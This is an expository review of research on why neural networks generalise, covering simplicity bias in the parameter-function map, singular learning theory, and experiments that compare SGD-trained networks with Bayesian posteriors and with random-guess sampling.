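No program can compute K for every string. Running all short programs to see which print the string doesn't work, because some would never stop and there is no general method for telling which. Researchers therefore replace K with a computable approximation such as the Lempel-Ziv measure. The bound is then no longer a theorem, and the constants have to compensate for the approximation error. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity among them, and take b to be about zero unless sampled data suggest otherwise. For the seven-bit network, the logarithm is 128. If the most complex function had a measured complexity of 160, a would be 0.8,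 and each additional piece in the string would lower the limit on its probability by a factor of nearly 50.

The bound does not prove that networks are biased at all. It allows simple functions to be rare, and a map that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy it. The bound also fails for complicated maps. Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 bits by a fixed matrix of random entries, each 1 or −1, and kept only the signs of the results. More than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the details of the matrix largely determined which outputs were common. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have yet to determine which systems show simplicity bias.

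### Where the unevenness comes from

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that a very simple network, a perceptron without a constant term, has such a bias. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. If it has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and every weight is as likely to be negative as positive, the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

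We can check this for two inputs whose weights have sizes 1 and 2. The signs can be (+, +), (−, +), (+, −) or (−, −), and the perceptron then labels three, two, one or none of the four possible input combinations as 1. The proof shows that each choice of signs gives a different count, whatever the sizes. Only one function has a count of 0 and only one has a count of 3, so each has probability 1/4. Two functions have a count of 1 and two have a count of 2, so these four have probability 1/8 on average. With seven inputs, the function that is always 0 has probability 1/128, while the seven functions that label a single combination as 1 have a combined probability of 1/128.

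The bias is towards low-entropy functions, which give nearly all inputs the same label. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that additional ReLU layers strengthen this bias in infinitely wide networks. Low entropy differs from simplicity, though. A function that copies one input bit is very simple, but it has the highest possible entropy because it labels exactly half of all inputs as 1. Among perceptron functions that label the same number of inputs as 1, the simpler ones were often more probable. This second bias, towards simplicity, matters more for generalisation because a training set that contains both labels rules out the constant functions.

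In networks with more layers, products of weights add to the unevenness. In the model y = abx, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, five of the nine settings give slope 0 because a single zero weight makes the product zero. Adding a second pair of weights gives y = (ab + cd)x, which has 81 settings. Slope 0 occurs in 33 of them, 25 because both products are zero and 8 because the products cancel. Slopes 1 and −1 occur in 20 settings each, but slopes 2 and −2 occur in only 4 each, because both products must be non-zero and have the same sign.

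A ReLU unit can switch off completely, even though weights drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never exactly zero and their products almost never cancel exactly. If the unit's sum is negative for every input, it always outputs zero, and the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the function. In a classifier, a small but nonzero weight may also leave every label unchanged. A function that needs only a few units therefore leaves the remaining weights a lot of freedom, while a function that needs every unit restricts all the weights. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the function unchanged, but this redundancy does not cause a bias because it multiplies the number of settings for nearly all functions by the same factor.

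Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes such redundancy mathematically. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, determines how quickly the volume shrinks. If each of d weights affects the loss independently near a single minimum, λ is d/2. Redundant weights make it smaller, so that more volume remains. Take two weights, a and b, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and let ε be 0.0001. With the loss a² + b², where λ = 1, only about 0.008% of weight space is within ε of the minimum. With the loss (ab)², which is the squared error of y = abx at x = 1 when the true slope is zero, λ is 1/2 and the share is 5.6%.

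The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the weights are drawn from the posterior distribution given the data. After n examples, the posterior favours regions of weight space where nL + λ log n is small, where L is the lowest average loss in the region. If two regions fit equally well, the posterior increasingly favours the one with the smaller λ as n grows. The result does not apply directly to gradient descent, which follows a path through weight space instead of drawing from the posterior. A region with a small λ is also simple only in the sense that it leaves the weights a lot of freedom. This may not match simplicity as measured by the length of a description or the number of pieces in a string.

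### Weakening the bias

If simplicity bias explains why networks generalise, networks with a weaker bias should generalise worse. ReLU networks are unsuitable for testing this because their prior barely changes with the scale of the random weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tanh, an activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1. When the weights of a deep tanh network are small, similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Large weights put the network in what theorists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

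Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks with ten layers of 40 units to learn functions of seven bits. They compared random starting weights at scales of 1 and 8, and kept the architecture, the optimiser (a variant of SGD) and the loss the same. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fitted all of them, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. When the target function was simple, the networks with large starting weights made significantly more errors. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the function that the other networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

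Even with large weights, the prior still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, by the paper's estimate. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). At α = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is close to what the small starting weights gave. At α = 0.8, a single function with K = 20 is 2^80 times as probable as one with K = 120, but all the functions with K = 120 together are 2^20, or about a million, times as probable as all those with K = 20.

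In classical learning theory, a limit on capacity prevents overfitting. Mingard, Rees and colleagues imposed such a limit in a further experiment by discarding every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen value. The error of a learner that picks at random among the remaining functions that fit the data grew in proportion to the limit. The error of networks with small starting weights hardly changed once the limit was higher than the complexity of the target. A strong enough prior can therefore apparently prevent overfitting without a limit on capacity.

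Fully connected tanh networks showed a similar pattern when trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more layers both led to higher test error. On the digits, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank when a quarter or half of the training labels were corrupted, which makes the target more complex.

The scale of the starting weights also affects training. Larger weights can make each step of SGD relatively smaller or move the network towards the kernel regime, so some of the extra errors might come from the optimiser. But the optimiser is less likely to be the main cause, because Mingard, Rees and colleagues found similar results without any training. For a similar problem with the squared loss, they calculated the Bayesian posterior using Gaussian processes, and it closely matched the results of SGD. They changed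 the initialisation, not the architecture, but the architecture determined how much the initialisation mattered, since the same change has little effect on the prior of a ReLU network.

### Which components create the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) varied the architecture itself. They gave two-input networks random weights and, without training them, evaluated each one on a regular grid of points. They measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by breaking it down into waves and taking the average frequency. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on compression, gave closely correlated results. They changed the networks' components and depth and the scale of the weights, but kept the grid and the form of the random distribution the same.

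| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (activation functions similar to ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalisation | No longer depends on weight scale |
| Skip connections | Very low for all activations, at any depth |
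| Gating (multiplying two signals in the network) | Rises with depth and weight scale, even with ReLU |

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the network's function without changing its shape. In a tanh network, larger weights turn a gentle slope into something close to a step, and several layers of steps can produce an intricate pattern.

As an extreme case, Teney and colleagues built a network out of sine waves with fixed frequencies, so that no frequency was more likely than another. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found the trained network practically useless. Gradient descent did not add the missing preference for simple functions, at least in this architecture.

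The same components had similar effects in a Transformer. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The sequences were already fairly repetitive, and they became simpler with ReLU in place of the standard GELU and more complex with tanh or sine. These experiments with random weights show how each component affects the prior, but most used very small networks. Also, two activation functions with equal complexity scores can still produce visibly different patterns.

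### What a bias before training can explain

A preference for simple functions hurts generalisation when the target is complex. Teney and colleagues showed this with a modular arithmetic task, in which the label depends on the remainder after dividing a sum of integers by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate more rapidly. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once a constant multiplier had shifted their prior towards more complex functions. Others failed with every multiplier, so a suitable level of complexity is not enough.

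A preference for simple functions can also lead to the wrong answer when the data allow a shortcut. In another experiment, both a handwritten digit and a band of colour predicted the training labels. Networks with a prior towards low complexity relied on the colour, and those with an intermediate preference learned the digit best. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to difficult problems should be distrusted, because they probably depend on superficial features that will not carry over to new settings.

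Ordinary networks therefore succeed on real data only if the data is simple in the way the networks favour. Teney and colleagues think this match arose partly because researchers tried many components and kept the ones that worked on real problems. If they are right, the popularity of ReLU, skip connections and normalisation is evidence about the data, and simplicity bias is not a property of neural networks in general.

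Another objection is that a bias at initialisation can explain trained networks only if training preserves it. Gradient descent can reach functions with a tiny prior probability, as it does whenever a network fits random labels. But an experiment by Teney and colleagues suggests that the architecture's preference persists during training. They took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one. Training did not lead to complex solutions. They conclude that the complexity of the initial function does not cause the complexity of the final one, and that both reflect the architecture.

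Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the connection quantitatively. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% when ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found and multiplied the average by the measured prior. The product predicted the main features of how complex the trained networks' functions were, for both scales of starting weights and for several targets and training-set sizes.

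This agreement is at the level of complexity, and each level contains a vast number of functions, so it doesn't show whether SGD finds individual functions as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also expect SGD to help networks learn useful features, and think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the prior.

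## Does SGD find functions as often as random sampling would?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared P_SGD with P_B one function at a time. They trained up to a million copies of the same network and counted how often each function appeared. They concluded that the two probabilities are close enough to suggest that the parameter-function map, not SGD, is the main source of inductive bias.

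### How the experiment counts functions

Mingard and colleagues used only tasks with two classes, such as separating even handwritten digits from odd ones. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a fixed test set, usually of 100 images. This still allows about 10^30 functions that fit the training data. With a larger test set, the same function would rarely appear twice. Doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed to see repeats.

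To estimate P_OPT, they drew starting weights from a Gaussian, trained the network until the first epoch at which it classified every training example correctly, and recorded the labels it predicted for the test set. They discarded runs that never fitted the data. In most experiments, they repeated this between 10,000 and a million times. In some, they trained for another 64 epochs after the network fitted the data.

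Guess and Check is impractical with thousands of training examples, so Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with the NNGP, using a different method for each loss. For the squared loss, they set the target outputs to 1 and −1. A Gaussian process has an exact formula for the distribution of its outputs on the test images, given outputs close to these targets on the training images. They drew a million sets of test outputs from this distribution and kept only the signs.

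Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no such formula. For this loss, they required only that each training output have the right sign, and used expectation propagation, which approximates each requirement with a Gaussian. This estimates the prior probability of any set of labels, so P(f)/P(S) gives an estimate of P_B(f|S). They calculated this for the functions the optimiser had already found.

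### How closely the probabilities agree

The main experiment trained a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, on 10,000 digits with SGD and the squared loss. A million training runs and a million posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each. A function's probability under SGD and its posterior probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. By comparison, the average probability across all 10^30 functions is about 10^−30.

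Mingard and colleagues also used expectation propagation to estimate P_B for labellings with error rates from 0% to 100%. The estimates ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors rose. Good generalisation here requires a bias this strong because bad functions far outnumber good ones. More than half of all labellings have between 47 and 53 errors on the 100 images, and only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer.

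The correlation also held for other networks, optimisers and datasets. It was weaker with cross-entropy loss, possibly because expectation propagation is less accurate. In the table, a dash means the experiment did not provide an average error for posterior samples.

| Network and data | Optimiser and loss | Average test error, trained networks | Average test error, posterior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
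| Fully connected, digits | SGD, squared | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Fully connected, digits | AdaGrad, squared, 64 extra epochs | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| Fully connected, pictures of clothing | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.11% | – |
| Convolutional, pictures of clothing | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.25% | – |
| The same with max-pooling | Adam, cross-entropy | 1.96% | – |
| LSTM, film reviews | Adam, cross-entropy | 4.28% | – |
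| Fully connected, radar signals | Adam, squared | 4.59% | 5.41% |

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer's output. Adding it raised the probability of the most common function with one error, both under Adam and under the posterior. The change in architecture therefore improved both trained and randomly sampled networks.

The posterior matched SGD better than a standard theory of gradient descent did. That theory, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million functions from it, but only 65.8% of the SGD runs found one of these functions. They suspect that the infinitely small steps explain the mismatch.

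### Where the optimiser makes a difference

With Adam and cross-entropy on the digits, the average test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Multiplying the learning rate by four brought the error for batches of 512 down to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had almost the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With the squared loss, larger batches instead gave lower error.

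The choice of optimiser had a similar effect. Adam and AdaGrad had very similar probabilities of finding a given function, as did RMSProp and Adadelta (another adaptive method), but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. These differences also depended on batch size, since Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSProp with batches of 128.

Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects because they separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from that of how to make a network generalise better. For the first question, the difference between batch sizes is small, because errors of 1% and 3% are both far below the alternative of nearly 50%. But the difference would matter to someone choosing a training method, because one batch size gives more than twice the error of another.

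Randomising 20% of the training labels produced a larger disagreement. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Most training runs therefore found functions that random sampling would hardly ever find. The trained networks also had a higher average test error, at 13.4% compared with 5.80% for the posterior.

### Why a search might behave like a random draw

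Gradient descent follows a path through weight space, so there is no general reason for it to find each function with a probability proportional to the function's volume. Mingard and colleagues suggest that it roughly does, because the volumes are so unequal. Suppose one function fills 10^20 times as much of weight space as another. If the optimiser is biased towards the smaller one by a factor of a thousand, it will still find the larger one 10^17 times as often. But if the volumes differ only by a factor of ten, the same bias means it will find the smaller one 100 times as often.

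The argument correctly predicts that agreement weakens when the posterior is less biased, as it is with random labels. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 digits, the posterior became more biased and correlated more closely with P_OPT, which also fits the argument.

Another possible explanation is that noise makes the weights wander until their distribution resembles the posterior. But this could take far too long, and most of the experiments stopped as soon as the network fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues think a better analogy is the evolution of RNA molecules, where a mutating population tends to reach the shapes that the most genetic sequences produce, because it finds them first.

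In the linear example with x = (1, 2), gradient descent from a random Gaussian start reproduced the posterior exactly, because it changed only the part of the weights that the data determine. The same argument applies to a very wide network if we train only its last layer with the squared loss, because the network's output is linear in that layer's weights.

Training all the layers of a very wide network also makes it behave like a linear model. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) starts from the result that gradient descent in a wide network computes the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. This process uses the NTK to measure how similar two inputs are, whereas the NNGP uses a different measure. Theory therefore predicts that P_OPT will resemble the NNGP posterior but not match it exactly.

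### How much the agreement proves

The 913 shared functions are weaker evidence than they appear. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of one probability for each image. If ten images are hard and the rest are almost always classified correctly, those ten alone produce 2^10 = 1,024 functions. Two methods with the same error rate on each of the ten images will then give all 1,024 functions about the same probabilities. A very different learner might also misclassify the same badly written digits. The NTK result shows that methods don't always agree, but a comparison with learners unrelated to neural networks would have made the test stronger.

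Agreement within a factor of ten also allows large differences in accuracy. If the error-free function had a probability of 50% under the posterior and 5% under the optimiser, the two would still agree within a factor of ten. This is why Adam's error could more than double between batch sizes while its probabilities remained correlated with the same posterior.

The range of hundreds of orders of magnitude applies only to P_B. A million training runs cannot measure probabilities much below one in a million, so nobody knows how rarely SGD finds the worst functions. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that P_SGD falls in the same way as P_B. The runs do show that bad functions are rare in training, which is enough to support the claim that SGD generalises well, but not the claim that it samples from the posterior.

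The posterior for the squared loss also differs slightly from the one Guess and Check would produce, because it requires training outputs close to 1 or −1, whereas Guess and Check accepts any output with the right sign. The cross-entropy experiments used the same condition as Guess and Check, but relied on a cruder approximation and covered only functions the optimiser had found.

Both methods treat the network as infinitely wide. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, acknowledge that the NNGP cannot capture how generalisation depends on layer width, and that neither it nor expectation propagation has rigorous error guarantees. Without pooling, a convolutional network has the same NNGP as a network that uses separate weights at every position, so the infinite-width limit loses the benefit of sharing weights.

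Finally, these were easy tasks with two classes, and most of the networks misclassified less than 5% of the test set. Mingard and colleagues expect that the optimiser's bias may be larger on harder problems. Their results support the claim that a random network that fits simple image data would usually generalise well, and that SGD adds little to this, but they are much weaker evidence about large networks on difficult tasks.

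### Larger margins than a random draw would have

Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *On the Implicit Biases of Architecture and Gradient Descent*, argue that both the architecture and gradient descent matter for generalisation. They bounded and estimated the average test error of functions drawn from the NNGP posterior, and found that it was better than chance. This supports the view that typical networks that fit the data already generalise fairly well. But they also found that functions with a much larger margin than is typical under the posterior generalise substantially better, and that gradient descent can select them.

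The linear example shows how a large margin can matter. The classifier has score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and Gaussian weights of variance 1, and the training example (1, 2) has a positive label. The new input (1, 0) gets a positive label whenever w₁ > 0. Guess and Check accepts every draw with w₁ + 2w₂ > 0. Gradient descent with the squared loss instead starts from random weights and moves the training example's score to a chosen target.

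| Method | Probability that (1, 0) gets a positive label |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 65% |
| Gradient descent to a target of 1 | 59% |
| Gradient descent to a target of 5 | 87% |
| Gradient descent to a target of 10 | 99% |

After gradient descent, the new input's score has a mean of one fifth of the target and a standard deviation of 0.89, which comes from the random initialisation. Raising the target raises the mean but not the standard deviation, so the initialisation eventually stops affecting the label. With a large target, nearly all runs therefore give the label that most random draws would give, while a single draw from Guess and Check gives the opposite label about a third of the time.

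Bernstein's thesis, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022), develops this idea for neural networks. A Bayes point machine is a single classifier that approximates the majority vote of many. Bernstein argues that the networks that fit the data concentrate around such a classifier as their width grows and their margin grows relative to the size of their weights. His experiments with seven-layer networks that classify digits as odd or even fit this account. A single network trained to a large margin had about the same test error as a majority vote among 501 networks trained to small margins, and a lower error than those networks had on average.

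Bernstein and Yue describe the functions with the largest margins as the least probable under the posterior, while Mingard and colleagues find that the most probable functions generalise best. These results are compatible because the papers define functions differently. Bernstein and Yue's functions have numerical outputs, and a Gaussian prior gives very large outputs a low probability density. Mingard and colleagues distinguish functions only by the labels they assign. In the linear example, the weights (10, 20) are an extremely unlikely draw, but they give every input the same label as the much likelier weights (1, 2).

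The stopping rule could also have hidden some of the optimiser's bias. Under cross-entropy, margins keep growing after the network has fitted every example, but most of Mingard and colleagues' runs ended before this could have much effect. In the longer AdaGrad runs, how often the optimiser found each function still correlated strongly with the posterior. This suggests that growing margins did not much change which functions the optimiser favoured on these tasks, though they could still have changed the average error.

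### One network or the average of many

P_B describes single random networks, but Bayesian methods usually predict by averaging over many networks drawn from the posterior, and the average can be more accurate than a typical network. The table above gives an extreme example. If the true label is positive, a single draw is right 65% of the time, while a majority vote over enough draws is almost always right.

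If a Bayesian average over posterior samples beats one network trained by SGD, the averaging could be responsible, and a typical sample might be no better than the trained network. A fair test would compare one sample with one trained network, or an average of samples with an average of trained networks. Because averaging usually helps, a Bayesian average that does worse than a single trained network is stronger evidence that SGD has a useful bias.

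According to Mingard and colleagues, studies using Gaussian processes found that Bayesian and SGD-trained networks generalise about equally well on datasets such as CIFAR-10. They note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they approximated the posterior of finite-width networks with Monte Carlo methods, which explore weight space by a long random walk. SGD may depart from the posterior when networks have finite width, but the differences could also come from a random walk too short to represent the posterior properly, or from a poor choice of prior.

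### When training remembers where it started

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* gives clearer evidence that SGD can depart from the Bayesian posterior, P_B. When its image networks were trained with SGD at a low learning rate, their test accuracy depended strongly on the scale of the starting weights. That scale should barely affect P_B in networks with batch normalisation, so the networks trained from different scales cannot all match P_B.

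Das and colleagues attribute this dependence to how strongly training pushes the weights away from their starting scale. For SGD, they measure this by summing η²/b over all steps, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The number of steps per epoch is proportional to 1/b, so for a fixed number of epochs and the same shape of learning-rate schedule, the sum is proportional to η²/b². The third column of the table applies this rule.

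| Initial learning rate | Batch size | Total relative to the first row | Gap in test accuracy between best and worst scale (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The gap shrinks substantially only when the total grows by a factor of thousands. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 multiplies the total by only about 17, which may be why it made almost no difference. An L2 penalty on the weights was far more effective, reducing the gap to 0.3 points for both batch sizes at a learning rate of 0.01.

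Das and colleagues conclude that the bias of a trained network is the architecture's prior after the training procedure has filtered it. Their results are compatible with a weaker form of Mingard and colleagues' claim, since the networks in the first row still generalised to some extent even at the worst scale, classifying more than half of the test images correctly. But a difference of 26.5 points is hard to describe as fine-tuning.

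Weight decay can also strengthen a bias already present in the prior. Mingard (2025), in his thesis *Generalisation and optimisation in neural networks*, studies a simplified network with discrete weights whose functions correspond to logical formulas such as "(A and B) or (not C)". Random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short formulas. The length of a function's shortest formula also determines how small the weights can be, so weight decay further penalises long formulas. Adding weight decay significantly improved generalisation.

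### Networks that learn features

SGD and the posterior should agree most closely in wide networks, where training hardly changes the features, meaning the quantities that the hidden units compute. Suppose a network's output is the weighted sum of the values of n hidden units, divided by √n, and the weights and values are all about 1 in size. To raise the output by 1, each weight only has to change by about 1/√n, which is 25% with 16 units and 1% with 10,000. The weights into the hidden units change by similarly small amounts, so a very wide network of this kind fits the data with almost the same features it had at the start.

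The NNGP also has fixed features. Its measure of how similar two inputs are depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, not on the training labels. If a network learns during training to treat two different photographs of a dog as similar, neither the NNGP nor the NTK can describe that change. Mingard's thesis argues that optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks and that feature learning appears where this approximation fails.

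But random sampling can also select features if the network is finite. In the model y = abx with weights of −1, 0 or 1, the weight b is 0 in a third of all settings, and the hidden value bx then carries no information about the input. But b is never 0 in the settings that fit the example x = 1, y = 1. Guess and Check therefore changes the distribution of the hidden layer without gradients, by rejecting the settings with useless features.

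When a trained network differs from the NNGP posterior, either the optimiser or the assumption of infinite width could be responsible. In an online discussion, Mingard agreed that a network's inductive bias depends on its width, and said he believed wider networks are typically better, though he knew of counterexamples. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare trained networks with random draws of the same finite network.

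## Can random guessing replace gradient descent?

On a small enough task, researchers can draw networks at random until some fit the training data, then compare these with trained networks of the same architecture. This avoids the infinite-width approximation but limits the training set to a few dozen examples. Methods from statistical physics raise the limit to a few hundred. The results conflict, and the studies differ in how training started, how the compared networks were matched, and how much data was used.

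### Good and bad fits close together

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, looked for networks that fit the training data but fail on new data. They "poisoned" the loss by adding a term that is low when the network misclassifies a separate set of images. On photographs of house numbers, an 18-layer network classified 97.1% of test images correctly after ordinary training, and 28.2% after training with the same settings and the poisoned loss. Both versions classified every training image correctly. On a small two-dimensional dataset, they also started poisoned training from points all along SGD's path and found a fit that generalises badly near each one.

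Huang and colleagues then trained one image network, VGG-13, with eleven gradient methods and two that do not use gradients. The thirteen differed in accuracy, but all generalised far better than a linear model with enough weights to fit the training data perfectly. They concluded that the preference for fits that generalise well comes largely from the geometry of the loss, and only partly from the choice of optimiser. This evidence does not extend to random sampling. ProxProp, for example, picks each direction by solving a least-squares problem, but it still changes the weights step by step.

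Their explanation was that wider regions have far more volume in high dimensions. In a space with d dimensions, making a region wider by a factor k in every direction multiplies its volume by k^d. One of their networks had 269,722 weights, so a region only 9% wider in every direction has more than 10^10,000 times the volume. A search with any randomness would then almost never end up in the narrower region.

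Huang and colleagues estimated the volumes of the basins around minima for networks trained on the house-number images. From each minimum, they moved in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss crossed a cutoff. The volume is proportional to the average of r^d, where d is the number of parameters. The basins around minima that generalise well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around minima that generalise badly.

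That number is weaker evidence than it looks. The probability that a random draw lands on a bad fit depends on the total volume of all bad basins, but the experiment measured individual basins and did not count them. The bad minima also came from poisoned training, which may find unusually narrow minima. Because d is so large, the few longest of the 3,000 distances dominate the average of r^d. Huang and colleagues also leave open how to define volume so that rescaling the weights does not change it.

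They also built a task on which the volume explanation predicts that the network will fail. A circle separates red points from blue ones, and when the gap between them was wide, the network consistently found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, SGD picked out individual red points and bent the boundary away from the more numerous blue ones. With a narrow gap, a circle passes so close to the points that a small change in the weights would misclassify some of them, so circular solutions fill little volume. But an optimiser biased towards large margins would also avoid the circle, so either explanation could account for the result.

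### Guess and Check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, named the volume hypothesis and tested it with Guess and Check. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that classified all the training examples correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, which had to separate two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. LeNet could have fitted these examples and still misclassified all 10,000 test images. The guessed networks nevertheless did much better than linear models, and Chiang and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to SGD's.

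Guessing is too slow for larger training sets, so Chiang and colleagues used two other searches that need no gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random changes to the best weights found so far. On ten classes with 100 to 1,000 examples, both again reached accuracy similar to SGD's. Calculating a gradient is therefore not essential for finding a good solution. But Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a starting point little by little, so they may share a bias with gradient descent that a random draw lacks.

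Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and SGD-trained networks only if their normalised losses fell in the same range. They divided each network's scores by the size of its weights before calculating the loss, because larger weights alone can lower the loss of a network that already fits the training data. Without this matching, they say, SGD would do much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have a high normalised loss.

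A low normalised loss means that the scores are large relative to the weights, which is a kind of margin. If SGD generalises better because it finds larger margins, then matching the networks on normalised loss removes that advantage. The matched comparison can therefore show only that SGD adds little beyond a larger margin. For the volume hypothesis to hold, a typical guessed network must generalise as well as a typical trained one, so the unmatched averages are the relevant figures.

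### Starting weights that stalled SGD

Even the unmatched averages were close in the original experiment, and Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this to the weight initialisation. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When weights were drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's random weights to suit its number of inputs, SGD rose to 96.3% while guessing stayed about the same. The guessed networks therefore made more than four times as many mistakes as the SGD-trained ones, with an error of roughly 17% against 3.7%.

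The scale of the weights does not affect guessing. In a ReLU network without constant terms, scaling a layer's weights only rescales the scores. If the scores for 0 and 7 are 3 and 1, dividing a layer's weights by five makes them 0.6 and 0.2, and the answer is still 0. Drawing weights between −0.2 and 0.2 is the same as drawing them between −1 and 1 and dividing by five, so every draw gives the same labels and Guess and Check accepts the same draws.

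The scale of the weights matters a great deal for SGD. If the correct class's score exceeds the wrong one's by s, the gradient of the logistic loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e^s). At s = 30 this factor is about 10^(−13), so the example has almost no influence on the next step. LeNet has five layers of weights, so dividing every weight by five divides s by 5^5 = 3,125. This reduces s from 30 to about 0.01 and brings the factor close to one half. SGD that starts from small weights therefore keeps changing the network and increasing the margin after it has fitted every example, whereas training from large weights nearly stops once the last example is classified correctly.

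Peleg and Hein also took 500 networks they had found by randomly sampling weights from the Kaiming distribution, all of which already fitted the 16 images, and trained them further with SGD. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis on this task. Some networks that fit the images perfectly reach 95% test accuracy, but they must fill a small part of the volume, or guessing would find them more often.

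SGD's advantage here may come from more than larger margins. After one epoch of training from Kaiming initialisation, the SGD-trained networks had normalised losses similar to those of the guessed networks, but were more accurate at equal loss.

### How the normalisation changed the effect of width

Chiang and colleagues also reported that networks found by random guessing improve as they get wider, which would mean that good solutions take up a growing share of the volume. Peleg and Hein traced this result to how Chiang's group measured the size of the weights.

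Chiang and colleagues divided the scores by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where a layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This norm grows with width even if the layer becomes no more sensitive to its inputs. For example, a layer that passes on r independent signals, each at its original strength, never stretches an input, but its Frobenius norm is √r. Multiplying the norms compounds this growth across layers. A wide network can therefore compute much the same function as a narrow one and still get a smaller normalised score and a higher normalised loss. To fall in the same range of loss, it must have a larger true margin, so the wide networks in any given range are an unusually good selection of wide networks.

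Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the score with respect to the input, measured over the training and test images. Within a fixed range of the resulting loss, guessed networks became less accurate as width increased. Because the trend reverses with the choice of normalisation, neither version is good evidence about volume. Their main results therefore use plain averages over all networks that fit the training data, because these averages need no normalisation.

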